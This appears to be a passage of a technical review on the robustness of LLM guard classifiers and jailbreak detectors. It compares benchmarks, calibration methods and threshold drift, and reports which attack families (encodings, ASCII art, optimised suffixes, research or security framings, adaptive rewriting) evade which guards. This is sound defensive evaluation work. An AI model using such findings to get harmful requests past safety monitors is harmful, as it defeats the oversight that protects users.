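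Chunking can also remove context that the guard needs. A hateful sentence quoted in an article that condemns it may look harmful on its own, and a chunk boundary may split a harmful request in two. Overlapping chunks would reduce the risk of splitting a request but create more chances for false positives. When the harm is spread over a whole conversation, each chunk may be harmless on its own.

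## Do guard classifiers catch jailbreak styles they have not seen?

People who write jailbreaks are trying to get past the guard classifier, unlike most people who paste a long report into a chatbot. Jailbreaks therefore keep changing, but developers can train a guard only on those known at the time. How well the guard performs on later ones depends on whether attackers have changed only the wording, invented another type of attack, or studied the guard itself.

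### Three meanings of "new attack"

If a guard's training data includes many role-play jailbreaks but no encoded text, a role-play prompt with a different character is a new wording of a known attack, while an encoded harmful request belongs to a new attack family. An adaptive attacker, by contrast, submits prompts to the guard, sees which ones it blocks, and revises them until one passes.

Recall on a fixed set of prompts, even one with new wordings and new jailbreak families, overstates a guard's protection against an adaptive attacker, who needs only one prompt that works. If a guard flags 95% of rewordings and its errors are independent, an attacker has a 64% chance of getting at least one of 20 attempts past it, and a 92% chance with 50 attempts. Attempts at the same request aren't independent, but an attacker can also learn from each failure.

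Most published tests of guards use fixed prompts. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) deliberately excludes attacks optimised against a particular model and attacks spread over several messages. *CircleGuardBench*, a benchmark from the company White Circle, uses jailbreaks found by repeated trials against a language model. These prompts get past the model's own refusals but may not get past a guard.

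### Ten guards on 145 newly written prompts

Richard Young tested ten open guard models on 1,445 English prompts in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025). Of these prompts, 1,300 are public and consist of 100 plain harmful requests, 700 jailbreaks from two online collections, and 500 benign messages. Young wrote the other 145 for the study and labelled 135 of them harmful. Many present a request as academic research or corporate security testing.

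Qwen3Guard's 8-billion-parameter version classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly and 33.8% of the new ones. The accuracy of the 5-billion-parameter Granite Guardian 3.2 fell only 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young suggests Granite Guardian may be the better choice for a company that expects new attacks.

These figures measure accuracy, and benign prompts make up 38% of the public set but only 7% of the new one. This difference alone can produce a large gap in accuracy. A guard that catches 22% of harmful prompts and passes 97% of benign ones on both sets would have an accuracy of 51% on the public set and 27% on the new one. Llama Guard 3 scored 51.1% on the public set and 24.8% on the new one.

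Recall can be calculated from the published figures, but only as a range, because they don't show how many of the ten new benign prompts each guard classified correctly.

| Guard | Accuracy, public / new | Recall, public (calculated) | Recall, new (calculated) | Benign prompts misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% / 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% | 9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 (8B) | 84.8% / 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% | 12% |
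| Nemotron Safety 8B | 64.8% / 24.1% | 48–49% | 19–26% | 10% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 (5B) | 56.2% / 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% | 34% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 51.1% / 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% | 3% |

Qwen3Guard still drops by at least 53 points, so the mix of prompts doesn't explain its result. Llama Guard 3's drop nearly disappears, but only because it also misses most of the public jailbreaks.

Granite Guardian 3.2's small gap is a poor reason to choose it. It flagged half of the harmful prompts and 26% of the benign ones. It also seems to have given no readable verdict on about 38% of harmful and 9% of benign prompts. The study counts these missing verdicts as errors. Software that also blocks prompts when the guard gives no readable verdict would stop 87.5% of the harmful prompts and 34% of the benign ones.

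Some of these unreadable outputs were attempts to answer the prompt. Young estimates that Granite Guardian 3.2 did this in 11.1% of its responses and Nemotron Safety in 13.6%. In one case, Granite Guardian wrote the fake news article that the prompt requested. Young regards this as a new way for a guard to cause harm, but users normally don't see a guard's output, so the main practical effect is a missing verdict. The test's instructions to the models may also have contributed to these failures. When Waibl and colleagues ran the same Nemotron model in its native format, it gave a verdict on all 1,400 prompts, though none of them was a jailbreak.

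### Is training-data contamination the cause?

Young takes Qwen3Guard's loss as a sign that it overfit to public benchmarks, and possibly that its training data contained the test prompts. This is plausible because one of the two jailbreak collections dates from 2022 and 2023, and anyone assembling safety data since then could have included it. Young acknowledges that the study can't prove contamination.

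With 145 prompts, the margin of error is about 8 points either way, far less than the gap, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But one person wrote all the prompts, and six of the categories labelled harmful have only ten prompts each. A guard that handles one framing badly will miss many similar prompts, so the set provides fewer than 145 independent tests.

The new prompts also ask for different things. One asks how an organisation would detect and limit a disinformation campaign, and another asks which household chemicals people should never mix. Some are customers' attempts to get a refund after the deadline. A guard following an ordinary content policy could allow all of these, and each would count as a miss if the study labelled it "harmful". The study reports strong agreement between annotators on the labels (a Cohen's kappa of 0.89), but that doesn't mean the guards' policies cover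 the prompts.

Labels on the public prompts may have the opposite problem, because some collected jailbreaks could be templates that tell the chatbot to ignore its rules without asking for anything harmful. A guard that has learned to recognise such templates would flag them and score well. It would do much worse on prompts that contain no template, even if it had never trained on any of the public prompts. The drop would come from a new attack family rather than from contamination.

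The difficulty of the prompts also seems to matter, since most of these guards already did poorly on public jailbreaks. Averaged across all the guards, the error rate was 9% to 28% across categories of plain public requests, 55% to 57% on public jailbreaks, and 77% on the new research-framed prompts. It was 97% on the 28 prompts framed as corporate security work, and the best guard caught only a quarter of those.

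To separate the explanations, an evaluator could test several versions of the same harmful requests:

| Version | What a large fall in recall would suggest |
|---|---|
| Published prompt, unchanged | (baseline) |
| Same request and attack family, new wording | memorised text |
| Same request, professional framing | weakness on that framing |
| New request in the published template | dependence on familiar requests |

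Each version would need a benign counterpart and labels that follow the guard's own policy. With 300 requests, the evaluator could estimate each difference to within about 5 points if a fifth of the pairs changed label. For guards with public training data, such as WildGuard, the evaluator could check for contamination directly by searching that data for the test prompts.

The requests vary less in a smaller test in *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), so a change of subject can't easily explain the drop in performance. An 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard blocked 72 of 100 plain harmful prompts, but it blocked 50% of jailbreak prompts that used a template, 20% of those that used computer code, and 12% of those encoded in Base64. *AdaptiveGuard* describes the attacks as unseen in training, but this is an assumption, because outsiders can't inspect the guard's full training data. The reported test also has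 no benign prompts in the same formats, so it doesn't show whether the guard had stopped recognising harm or had become less likely to flag anything.

### Detection by attack family

BELLS-O does include those benign prompts. Waibl and colleagues, none of whom works for a guard vendor, evaluated 33 systems from 17 developers with a grant from the UK's AI Security Institute. Of the 19 systems they tested on jailbreaks, five are dedicated detectors of jailbreaks or prompt injections, and fourteen are general language models given a one-line instruction to answer whether a prompt is harmful. They tested guard models such as Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard only on undisguised text, so the benchmark doesn't rank them on jailbreaks.

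The main jailbreak set starts from 620 harmful and 100 benign requests. The researchers applied thirteen techniques in three groups:

- obfuscation of the text, which includes encodings, languages with little training data, structured formats, ASCII art (pictures made of keyboard characters), altered words and added suffixes;
- psychological scenarios, such as role play, appeals to authority and nested fiction;
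- manipulation of the surrounding text, through few-shot and distraction attacks, which place the request among harmless questions and answers.

The five psychological techniques share one set of prompts, which leaves nine sets and 6,406 prompts in total. A benign request keeps its benign label when disguised. The table gives detection rate, then FPR, in per cent:

| Attack family | Lakera Guard | PIGuard | LLM Guard | Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | GPT-5.4 |
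|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encodings | 75 / 58 | 80 / 79 | 55 / 43 | 0 / 0 | 92 / 2 |
| Low-resource languages | 83 / 20 | 17 / 8 | 63 / 36 | 1 / 0 | 87 / 0 |
| Structured formats | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 89 / 82 | 53 / 37 | 95 / 25 |
| ASCII art | 43 / 44 | 90 / 88 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 21 / 1 |
| Altered words | 94 / 68 | 39 / 51 | 38 / 59 | 19 / 13 | 91 / 0 |
| Added suffixes | 92 / 8 | 49 / 44 | 1 / 0 | 10 / 4 | 90 / 0 |
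| Psychological scenarios | 99 / 94 | 91 / 94 | 52 / 63 | 69 / 62 | 92 / 12 |
| Few-shot | 93 / 41 | 6 / 1 | 52 / 64 | 2 / 0 | 91 / 0 |
| Distraction | 92 / 49 | 7 / 5 | 52 / 62 | 3 / 0 | 92 / 0 |

Lakera Guard detected few-shot and distraction attacks about as well as GPT-5.4, but its false positive rate was much higher. It caught 92.6% of the few-shot attacks and 91.6% of the distraction attacks, but it also flagged 41% and 49% of the benign prompts in the same formats. GPT-5.4 flagged none of those benign prompts. LLM Guard caught 52.4% and 51.6% of the attacks but flagged 64% and 62% of the benign prompts, so on these two sets, a flag from LLM Guard is weak evidence that a request is harmless.

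General models can also flag too many benign prompts. On encoded prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest detection rate of all 19 systems, 99.5%, but it also flagged 91.9% of benign prompts. GPT-5.2 caught 93.9% and flagged no benign prompts. The Claude figures may partly reflect Anthropic's own filters, because the researchers counted a prompt as flagged if the provider blocked it.

Each false positive rate comes from about 100 benign prompts, so it can be off by up to 10 points, and a measured rate of zero could mean a true rate of nearly 4%. These errors are too small to change the main comparisons.

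ASCII art was the hardest attack family to catch. Of the 19 systems, 17 caught less than half of the harmful prompts written in it. PIGuard and LLM Guard caught more, but they also flagged nearly every benign ASCII-art prompt. Waibl and colleagues didn't test whether any of the attacks works on a chatbot. If the protected model can't read the ASCII art either, a missed prompt may do no harm.

### Dedicated detectors and general language models

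BELLS-O also includes two public jailbreak collections and a set called BET, which combines several techniques in one prompt. These are averages over the four datasets, with FPR from the three that have benign prompts:

| System | Type | Detection | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | dedicated detector | 95% | 82% |
| GPT-5.2 | general model | 91% | 16% |
| gpt-oss-120b | general model | 88% | 15% |
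| GPT-5.4 | general model | 86% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | general model | 78% | 14% |
| PIGuard | dedicated detector | 73% | 59% |
| Mistral Large 3 | general model | 68% | 6% |
| LLM Guard | dedicated detector | 63% | 50% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | dedicated detector | 52% | 31% |

Waibl and colleagues conclude that dedicated detectors react to the form of an attack instead of the harm in the request. The BET results fit this conclusion, because the detectors flagged more of the prompts that combined several techniques, whether or not the request was harmful. As the number of combined techniques rose from one to three or more, the dedicated detectors' median detection rate rose from 59% to 79%, and their median false positive rate rose from 52% to 77%. BET uses only ten harmful requests and one benign sentence, so its exact rates may not hold for other requests.

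The labels favour the general models, though. BELLS-O counts it as a false positive when a detector flags a harmless request inside a jailbreak template, but a detector of attacks on a model's instructions is arguably right to flag the template. The general models were asked about harm, which is exactly what the labels measure. This difference could explain much of Lakera Guard's 82% false positive rate. It doesn't explain Prompt Guard 2's misses, because that model flagged almost none of the encoded, few-shot or distraction prompts, whether harmful or benign. It therefore missed the attacks whether they are defined by harmful content or by the use of a jailbreak. Those prompt families may be absent from its training data, but the test can't confirm this.

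GPT-5.4's low FPR also depends on which benign prompts it is tested on. It flagged 4% of the benign prompts in the main jailbreak set but 31% in WildJailbreak, whose benign prompts are also written to look like attacks. GPT-5.4 took 0.94 seconds per prompt and cost $0.94 per 1,000 prompts, compared with 0.21 seconds and $0.07 for PIGuard. Newer or larger models within a family mostly flagged fewer benign prompts without catching more attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, had an FPR of 14%, down from 26% for version 4.5, with almost the same detection rate.

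The order reversed on two prompt-injection datasets, where PIGuard caught 92.1% of injections with a false positive rate of 0.3%, while the best general model caught 69.2%. The general models were still classifying inputs by harm, and many injections contain nothing harmful. PIGuard's result also needs to be checked for overlap with its training data, because its recall fell sharply on an unfamiliar benchmark in Liu's tests.

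### Disguised prompts and plain answers

A chatbot may answer an encoded request in ordinary English, in which case an output guard that reads only the answer is classifying text similar to its training data. Suppose an input guard flags 12 of 100 encoded requests and the model answers 50 of the rest. An output guard with 82% recall on plain answers would miss 9 of those 50. If the attacker also gets the model to disguise its answers, and recall drops to 12%, the output guard would miss 44.

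Output guards have no general advantage on undisguised text. Waibl and colleagues tested the same systems on harmful prompts and on harmful answers to those prompts. The rates for prompts below leave out hate speech, which the answer set doesn't cover:

| System | Harmful prompts caught | Harmful answers caught |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | 96% | 96% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 (8B) | 94% | 91% |
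| WildGuard | 94% | 91% |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 74% | 70% |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 73% | 82% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65% | 92% |

All six classifiers had a false positive rate below 3% on both tasks. Llama Guard 4 and Claude Haiku did better on answers, but the other four did about the same or slightly worse. Any broader advantage from classifying answers to jailbreaks would therefore have to come from the way jailbreaks disguise the request.

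In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), output classifiers did better on a test set built with unfamiliar prompt transformations than on the ordinary one. The paper offers two explanations. The transformations were unfamiliar only to the input classifier, so the resulting answers weren't necessarily unlike the output classifier's training data. The jailbreaks also tended to make the model's answers worse and odd-looking, which may have made them easier to detect.

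The first explanation supports using an output guard, but it also means that the test didn't really measure how that guard handles unfamiliar text. The second describes an advantage that a better attack could remove. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the follow-up, reports that the protected model's performance fell to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another, and warns that attackers could probably find methods that preserve more of the model's ability.

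*Constitutional Classifiers++* also describes attacks in which the answer looks harmless unless the guard reads it with the prompt, for example because the answer replaces the names of chemicals with metaphors. Showing the output guard the prompt helps it interpret such answers, but a disguised prompt can also mislead it. Liu and colleagues' test with blank responses showed how strongly a prompt can affect Llama Guard 3's verdict on a response.

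Theoretical results are also mixed. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that output filters may be easier to design because they have more information, but it also proves that, under its assumptions, no efficient filter can detect every harmful output. The proof concerns cases where it is difficult to judge whether an answer is harmful, so it has little bearing on a plainly worded bomb recipe.

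Running a classifier on both prompts and responses doesn't necessarily stop an attacker who revises prompts automatically. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025) tested OpenAI's moderation classifier this way on a Llama model. PAIR, an attack in which a language model keeps rewriting the prompt, still succeeded more than half the time, and refusals of harmless prompts rose significantly. These results are for the whole system, so they don't show how often the classifier itself missed an attack.

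Testing the output guard separately could measure its value directly. The evaluator would save harmful and harmless answers and run the guard on each answer alone, then with a plain prompt, then with a disguised version of that prompt. Because the answer stays the same, any change in the verdict must come from the prompt. Repeating the test with disguised answers would show how much of the guard's advantage remains when the attacker disguises both the prompt and the answer.

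## Do confidence scores and thresholds keep their meaning on new traffic?

An operator can read a guard classifier's score as a probability, for example by automatically blocking prompts that score above 0.9 and sending less certain ones to a reviewer. An operator can also compare the score with a threshold that flagged few benign prompts in an earlier test. On new traffic, the probability may no longer match how often the guard is right, and the threshold may flag far more benign prompts than intended. Either can happen even if the guard still ranks harmful text above benign text as well as before.

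### Measuring the two failures

A guard's confidence is the probability of the label it chose. If "unsafe" has a probability of 0.82, the verdict is "unsafe" with 82% confidence. If it has a probability of 0.10, the verdict is "safe" with 90% confidence. To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort the verdicts into $M$ bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

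$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of verdicts in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total. Suppose a guard gives 1,000 verdicts. For 800 of them its confidence averages 97%, but only 85% are right, a gap of 12 points. The other 200 have an average confidence of 75% and an accuracy of 70%, a gap of 5 points. The ECE is 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 5, or 10.6%.

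Setting a threshold for a chosen FPR requires only benign prompts. The operator scores a set $C$ of them and picks the score that a share $\alpha$ exceeds:

$$\tau_\alpha = Q_{1-\alpha}\bigl(\{s(x) : x \in C\}\bigr)$$

The threshold $Q_{1-\alpha}$ is the $1-\alpha$ quantile of the classifier's scores on benign prompts, so with a target false positive rate (FPR) of 1% and 1,000 benign prompts, about ten score above it. That is too few to set the threshold precisely. Even on new traffic from the same source, the actual FPR could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.7%. With 5,000 prompts, the range narrows to about 0.7% to 1.3%.

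AUROC can't reveal either failure because it depends only on the order of the scores. If an unfamiliar style triples every margin between the "unsafe" and "safe" logits, a margin of 1 becomes 3, and the probability of "unsafe" rises from 73% to 95%. The order of the scores and every verdict at a threshold of 0.5 stay the same, so the guard's reported confidence is much higher but its accuracy is unchanged.

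Suppose benign scores follow a bell curve, the threshold gives an FPR of 5%, and the new style raises all scores by one standard deviation. AUROC again stays the same, but the FPR rises to 26%.

### How well does confidence match accuracy?

Liu and colleagues (2024) tested nine guard models and found that all had an average expected calibration error (ECE) above 10%, which they consider poor. The lowest averages were 14.4% on prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% on responses (MD-Judge, which classifies only responses). ECE also varied widely between datasets. For example, WildGuard's was 4.4% on SimpleSafetyTests and 33.8% on OpenAI's moderation set.

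Most verdicts from WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 had a confidence above 90%, and Liu and colleagues conclude that guard models tend to be overconfident. On jailbreak prompts, however, WildGuard was mostly underconfident. Its F1 score was 92.8%, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 34.9%. An F1 score that high means that at least 86.6% of the verdicts were right, so overconfidence can account for at most 13.4 points of the ECE. At least 21.5 points must come from verdicts that were right more often than their confidence implied. An operator who blocked only above 0.9 would therefore probably let through many jailbreaks that WildGuard flags at 0.5.

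Which model wrote a response also affects how reliable a guard's confidence is. On responses to jailbreaks, WildGuard's ECE was 9.2% when a Qwen model wrote the response and 37.3% when the older chatbot Koala did. A company that replaces its chatbot may therefore need to recheck its output guard's scores, even if the guard is unchanged.

More recent measurements show only modest improvement. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) reports an average ECE of 13.8% for Qwen3Guard and 8.8% for the paper's own guard, LLaDA-Guard, on datasets held out from LLaDA-Guard's training. LLaDA-Guard tests whether the label "safe" or "unsafe" makes the text itself more predictable, instead of only predicting the label. LLaDA-Guard's developers ran this comparison themselves, and they used different datasets from the 2024 study, so the two studies' averages aren't directly comparable.

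Hu found an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 13% for four guards from 2024, excluding benchmarks that overlapped with their training data. For six general language models used as moderators, ECE ranged from 12.6% to 36.8%. Llama 3.1 8B had an ECE of 3% on harmful items and 73% on benign ones, because it flagged most benign items with high confidence. OLMo 2 7B had an ECE of 31% on harmful items and 6% on benign ones. Its overall ECE of 12.7% was among the lowest, although it missed 54% of harmful items.

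A low ECE also doesn't guarantee that confidence is useful for choosing which items a person should review. Gemma 2 9B had a higher ECE than OLMo 2, but its confidence better separated right verdicts from wrong ones. When Hu removed the half of the items with the lowest confidence, the error rate on the rest fell from 17.3% to 8.4% for Gemma, but only from 32.2% to 24.7% for OLMo 2.

All of these figures also depend on the share of harmful items. Hu's benchmark is about half harmful. Suppose a guard is perfectly calibrated on such a mix, so that 80% of prompts with an unsafe score of 0.8 are harmful, or odds of 4 to 1. If only 1% of new traffic is harmful, but harmful and harmless prompts each look the same as before, the odds fall to 4 to 99. Only about 4% of prompts with a score of 0.8 are now harmful. The guard's FPR hasn't changed, but a reviewer who reads the score as an 80% probability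 will greatly overestimate the chance that a prompt is harmful.

### Good rankings with poor thresholds in guard models

Lek and colleagues' results also show how much a fixed threshold can matter for guard models. They report F1 at a threshold of 0.5 alongside the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which averages precision over all thresholds and, like AUROC, measures only ranking. These are four of their results:

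| Guard | Dataset | AUPRC | F1 at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | ToxicChat | 89.8 | 68.9 |
| NemoGuard 8B | ToxicChat | 82.0 | 76.8 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | SafeRLHF | 90.9 | 26.2 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | SafeRLHF | 88.4 | 62.7 |

On each dataset, the guard that ranks examples better has the lower F1 score. ShieldGemma 2B probably caught fewer than one in five unsafe responses in SafeRLHF, but it ranked them well, so a lower threshold would have helped considerably. Qwen3Guard seems to flag too much on ToxicChat, where it scores much higher in loose mode than in strict mode.

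The reason for these gaps is less clear. ToxicChat's labels are permissive, so its best threshold would be high even if the guard had been trained on similar text. An operator with a different policy would also need a different threshold.

### What temperature scaling and contextual calibration repaired

Temperature scaling divides both label logits by a number $T$ before converting them into probabilities:

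$$\hat p(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}/T}}{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}/T} + e^{z_{\text{safe}}/T}}$$

With a margin of 4, the probability of "unsafe" is 98%. A temperature of 2 lowers it to 88%, and a temperature of 4 to 73%. Developers choose the $T$ that best fits a set of labelled examples. The method doesn't change the ranking or any verdict at a threshold of 0.5, so it can correct overconfidence but can't help a guard catch more harmful text. If the operator moves the threshold along with the scores, the FPR stays the same too.

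In Hu's tests, temperature scaling reduced the general models' expected calibration error (ECE) by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The models were so overconfident that the best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. But Hu fitted each temperature on half of the benchmark and tested it on the other half, so the fitting and test items came from the same sources.

Liu and colleagues ran a harder test by fitting the temperature on XSTest and applying it to every other dataset. They also tried contextual calibration, which needs no labelled examples. It gives the guard an empty input, such as a single space, and treats any preference for one label as bias. It then divides each label's probability by its probability on the empty input and rescales the results to add up to 1. The table gives average ECE:

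| Guard and task | Original | Temperature scaling | Contextual calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2, prompts | 22.9% | 22.2% | 20.0% |
| Llama Guard 3, prompts | 16.1% | 16.1% | 15.4% |
| WildGuard, prompts | 14.4% | 14.0% | 24.1% |
| Llama Guard 3, responses | 24.0% | 22.0% | 30.6% |
| WildGuard, responses | 18.8% | 18.3% | 20.8% |
| MD-Judge, responses | 11.4% | 14.5% | 33.3% |

Temperature scaling made little difference on prompts. One temperature can't suit every dataset if the guard's confidence is too high on some and too low on others. For Llama Guard 3, scaling reduced the ECE on Aegis from 33.4% to 30.6% but raised it on OpenAI's moderation set from 13.9% to 16.0%. A temperature above 1, which lowers confidence, would probably increase the error on the jailbreaks where WildGuard's confidence was mostly too low already. Hu's much larger gains may partly reflect the general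 models' greater overconfidence, but Hu's test was also easier.

Liu and colleagues recommend contextual calibration for prompts, where it gave the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) for most guards. But unlike temperature scaling, it changes verdicts. Llama Guard 3 gives a blank prompt a 90.5% probability of being safe and 9.5% of being unsafe. Contextual calibration divides the guard's safe and unsafe probabilities for each prompt by these numbers, which is equivalent to lowering the threshold for an unsafe verdict from 0.5 to 0.095. WildGuard gives a blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe, so its threshold falls to 0.005.

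A guard with such a low threshold will look excellent on datasets that contain only harmful prompts. Contextual calibration lowered WildGuard's expected calibration error (ECE) from 6.3% to 0.1% on HarmBench, but raised it from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation set, where most prompts are benign. Llama Guard 3's improvement on prompts also comes entirely from the two datasets without benign prompts, while its average ECE on the other five rose slightly, from 19.2% to 19.9%. Contextual calibration is therefore risky for ordinary traffic, where nearly every prompt is benign.

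A third method, batch calibration, estimates the bias from the guard's average output on unlabelled traffic. It assumes that an uneven average reflects bias rather than an uneven mix of harmful and benign text. On SimpleSafetyTests, where every prompt is harmful, batch calibration raised Llama Guard 3's ECE from 7.6% to 24.9%. On ordinary traffic, where a large share of prompts are safe, it would correct for that share as if it were bias and push scores towards "unsafe".

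### Thresholds set on curated prompts

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test of whether a threshold keeps its FPR. They tested four jailbreak detectors that use a protected model's internal calculations, and repeated the test with four older open models. The detectors are a linear probe, GradSafe, HiddenDetect and MTK, which compares a prompt's activations at each layer with those of 1,600 reference prompts, half benign and half malicious. For comparison, they also tested a perplexity filter, which flags text to which a language model assigns low probability.

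The researchers set each threshold to an FPR of 5% on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of ordinary instructions. They then applied the same thresholds to 500 benign prompts that real users had typed, taken from ToxicChat. The table gives the realized FPR for each protected model:

| Detector | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
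| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Perplexity filter | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

With only 200 calibration prompts, a realized FPR of up to about 9% could be due to chance, so HiddenDetect's results are mostly compatible with the 5% target, while the other detectors' results mostly aren't. On WildChat, a second collection of real prompts, the FPR exceeded 5% in 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model. Removing prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak made little difference, so mislabelled attacks probably aren't the main cause of the excess false positives.

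The small calibration set isn't the cause either. When the researchers set MTK's threshold on equally small samples from ToxicChat, the FPR was lower than with the Dolly threshold. For MTK and the linear probe, part of the explanation is that their reference data also includes other Dolly prompts, so they score Dolly prompts as unusually safe. But the perplexity filter has no reference data and still missed the target on all four models.

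Even on familiar data, the threshold for one version of a classifier may not suit another. *Gate AI* reports that the best thresholds for five versions of its commercial detector, trained on overlapping parts of the same pool, ranged from 0.20 to 0.65, although all five had an F1 score near 98.6%. An operator who kept a threshold of 0.65 after receiving the second version would be using a very different setting from the developer's. A useful check from the same source is to find the threshold that gives the target false positive rate on each dataset. If those thresholds differ widely, no single threshold will keep the rate on target on all of them.

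### Attacks that score just below the threshold

Setting the threshold on real users' prompts brought MTK's FPR back to between 3.2% and 5.4%. But on Llama 2, its average detection rate across twelve attack families fell from 96.5% with the Dolly threshold to 57.0% with the new one, because much of the earlier rate had come from flagging a large share of all prompts.

The average also hides large differences between attack families. Each cell in the table gives AUROC, then the share of attacks that MTK detected at the new threshold:

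| Attack family | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffixes (SAA) | 0.94 / 11% | 0.92 / 0.2% | 0.98 / 100% | 0.85 / 3% |
| Translation into Zulu | 0.90 / 3% | 0.98 / 75% | 0.96 / 69% | 0.87 / 11% |
| Evolved templates (AutoDAN) | 0.97 / 94% | 0.98 / 96% | 0.93 / 11% | 0.96 / 74% |
| Split requests (DrAttack) | 0.92 / 58% | 0.96 / 86% | 0.93 / 12% | 0.96 / 79% |
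| Repeated rewriting (PAIR) | 0.94 / 77% | 0.96 / 83% | 0.98 / 91% | 0.94 / 73% |

A classifier can have an AUROC of 0.94 and still detect no attacks at its chosen threshold. If every attack in a family scores higher than 94% of benign prompts and lower than the other 6%, the AUROC is 0.94, but a threshold that flags 5% of benign prompts misses every attack. MTK came close to this on the suffix attacks on Llama 2, detecting 11% of them at a realized false positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%.

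That family originally contained a single harmful request with different suffixes, so the researchers built a new set with 850 different requests. Detection stayed almost the same, at 11% on Llama 2 and 0.7% on Llama 3. Removing the suffixes raised it to 94% and 97%. The suffixes, not the subject of the request, kept the scores below the threshold on these two models.

MTK isn't unusual in this respect. Of the 16 combinations of an internal detector and a model, 11 detected less than 20% of at least one sizeable attack family despite an AUROC of 0.85 or more on that family. At an FPR of 1%, the best internal detector, the linear probe on Llama 3, caught 41.6% of attacks on average. MTK had a higher average AUROC on the same model (0.96 compared with 0.94) but caught only 17.4%.

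MTK's detection rates also depend on its choice of reference prompts. The researchers replaced 200 of its 800 malicious reference prompts with examples of the suffix attack and set the threshold again. On Llama 3, average detection of that attack rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven attack families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. Replacing the same number with ordinary harmful prompts did not change detection of the suffix attack. On Mistral, the suffix examples reduced detection of the suffix attack from 44% to 32% and of the other families from 47% to 10%. Adding examples of a missed attack can therefore reduce detection of both that attack and others, and a developer would notice only by testing every family again.

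These results come from known attacks that nobody adapted to the detectors. Some families have as few as 19 prompts, so the averages are less certain than the results for the families in the table.

### How much of this applies to guard models?

Tehabsim and colleagues didn't test any guard models, but the procedure for setting a threshold is the same for every classifier that returns a score. The problem also affected the perplexity filter, which doesn't read internal activations. Guard models' false positive rates also change between sources, as Llama Guard 3's did between ordinary requests and legal questions. Operators should therefore expect to need recent benign prompts from their own users to set a guard model's threshold.

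The exact figures don't apply to guard models. A guard model has usually been trained on far more labelled text than these detectors, and many operators use its default threshold instead of setting one for a particular FPR. The effect of MTK's reference prompts applies even less directly, because a guard model doesn't compare inputs with stored examples.

Some classifiers that read only text detect attacks unevenly at a low FPR. PIGuard, for example, has very different recall on BIPIA and AgentDojo, both at an FPR of 1%. Nobody appears to have published a similar test for the main guard models, with thresholds set on real users' prompts and detection reported by attack family.

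### What a higher false positive rate costs

Small changes in FPR matter because harmful prompts are usually rare. If $\pi$ is the share of harmful traffic and $R$ is recall, precision is:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}$$

Suppose 10,000 prompts reach a guard and 1% of them are harmful, which makes 100 harmful and 9,900 benign prompts. With a recall of 90%, the results at three false positive rates would be:

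| FPR | Harmful prompts flagged | Benign prompts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 5% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 27.2% | 90 | 2,693 | 3% |

At the intended false positive rate (FPR) of 5%, a reviewer would find about 15 harmful prompts in every 100 flagged. At 27.2%, MTK's realized FPR on Mistral, the reviewer would find 3 in every 100 and have almost five times as many flagged prompts to read. *Gate AI* aims for an FPR of 1% because, according to the vendor, operators report that users start to ignore or bypass the detector above that level.

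A recall of 90% at an FPR of 1% is optimistic for the detectors in *Beyond AUROC*. On Llama 3, the linear probe had a recall of 41.6% and an actual FPR of 0.4% when its threshold was set for a 1% FPR. With the threshold set for a 5% FPR, recall was 68.3% and the actual FPR was 3.0%. On the same 10,000 prompts, the second threshold would catch about 27 more harmful prompts and flag about 257 more benign ones. It is worth choosing only if missing a harmful prompt is more than about ten times as bad as a false alarm.

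Hu compares moderators with a formula that weighs the two errors in this way:

$$\text{cost} = (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR} + \pi\lambda\,\text{FNR}$$

Here $\lambda$ is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. If the two are equally bad and 1% of traffic is harmful, a guard with an FPR above about 1% is worse than no guard. A company that uses a guard with a 5% FPR on such traffic is implicitly treating a miss as several times worse than a false alarm. If the actual FPR rises to 27%, a miss would have to be about 30 times as bad as a false alarm to justify using the guard at 90% recall.

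### Probes after an update to the protected model

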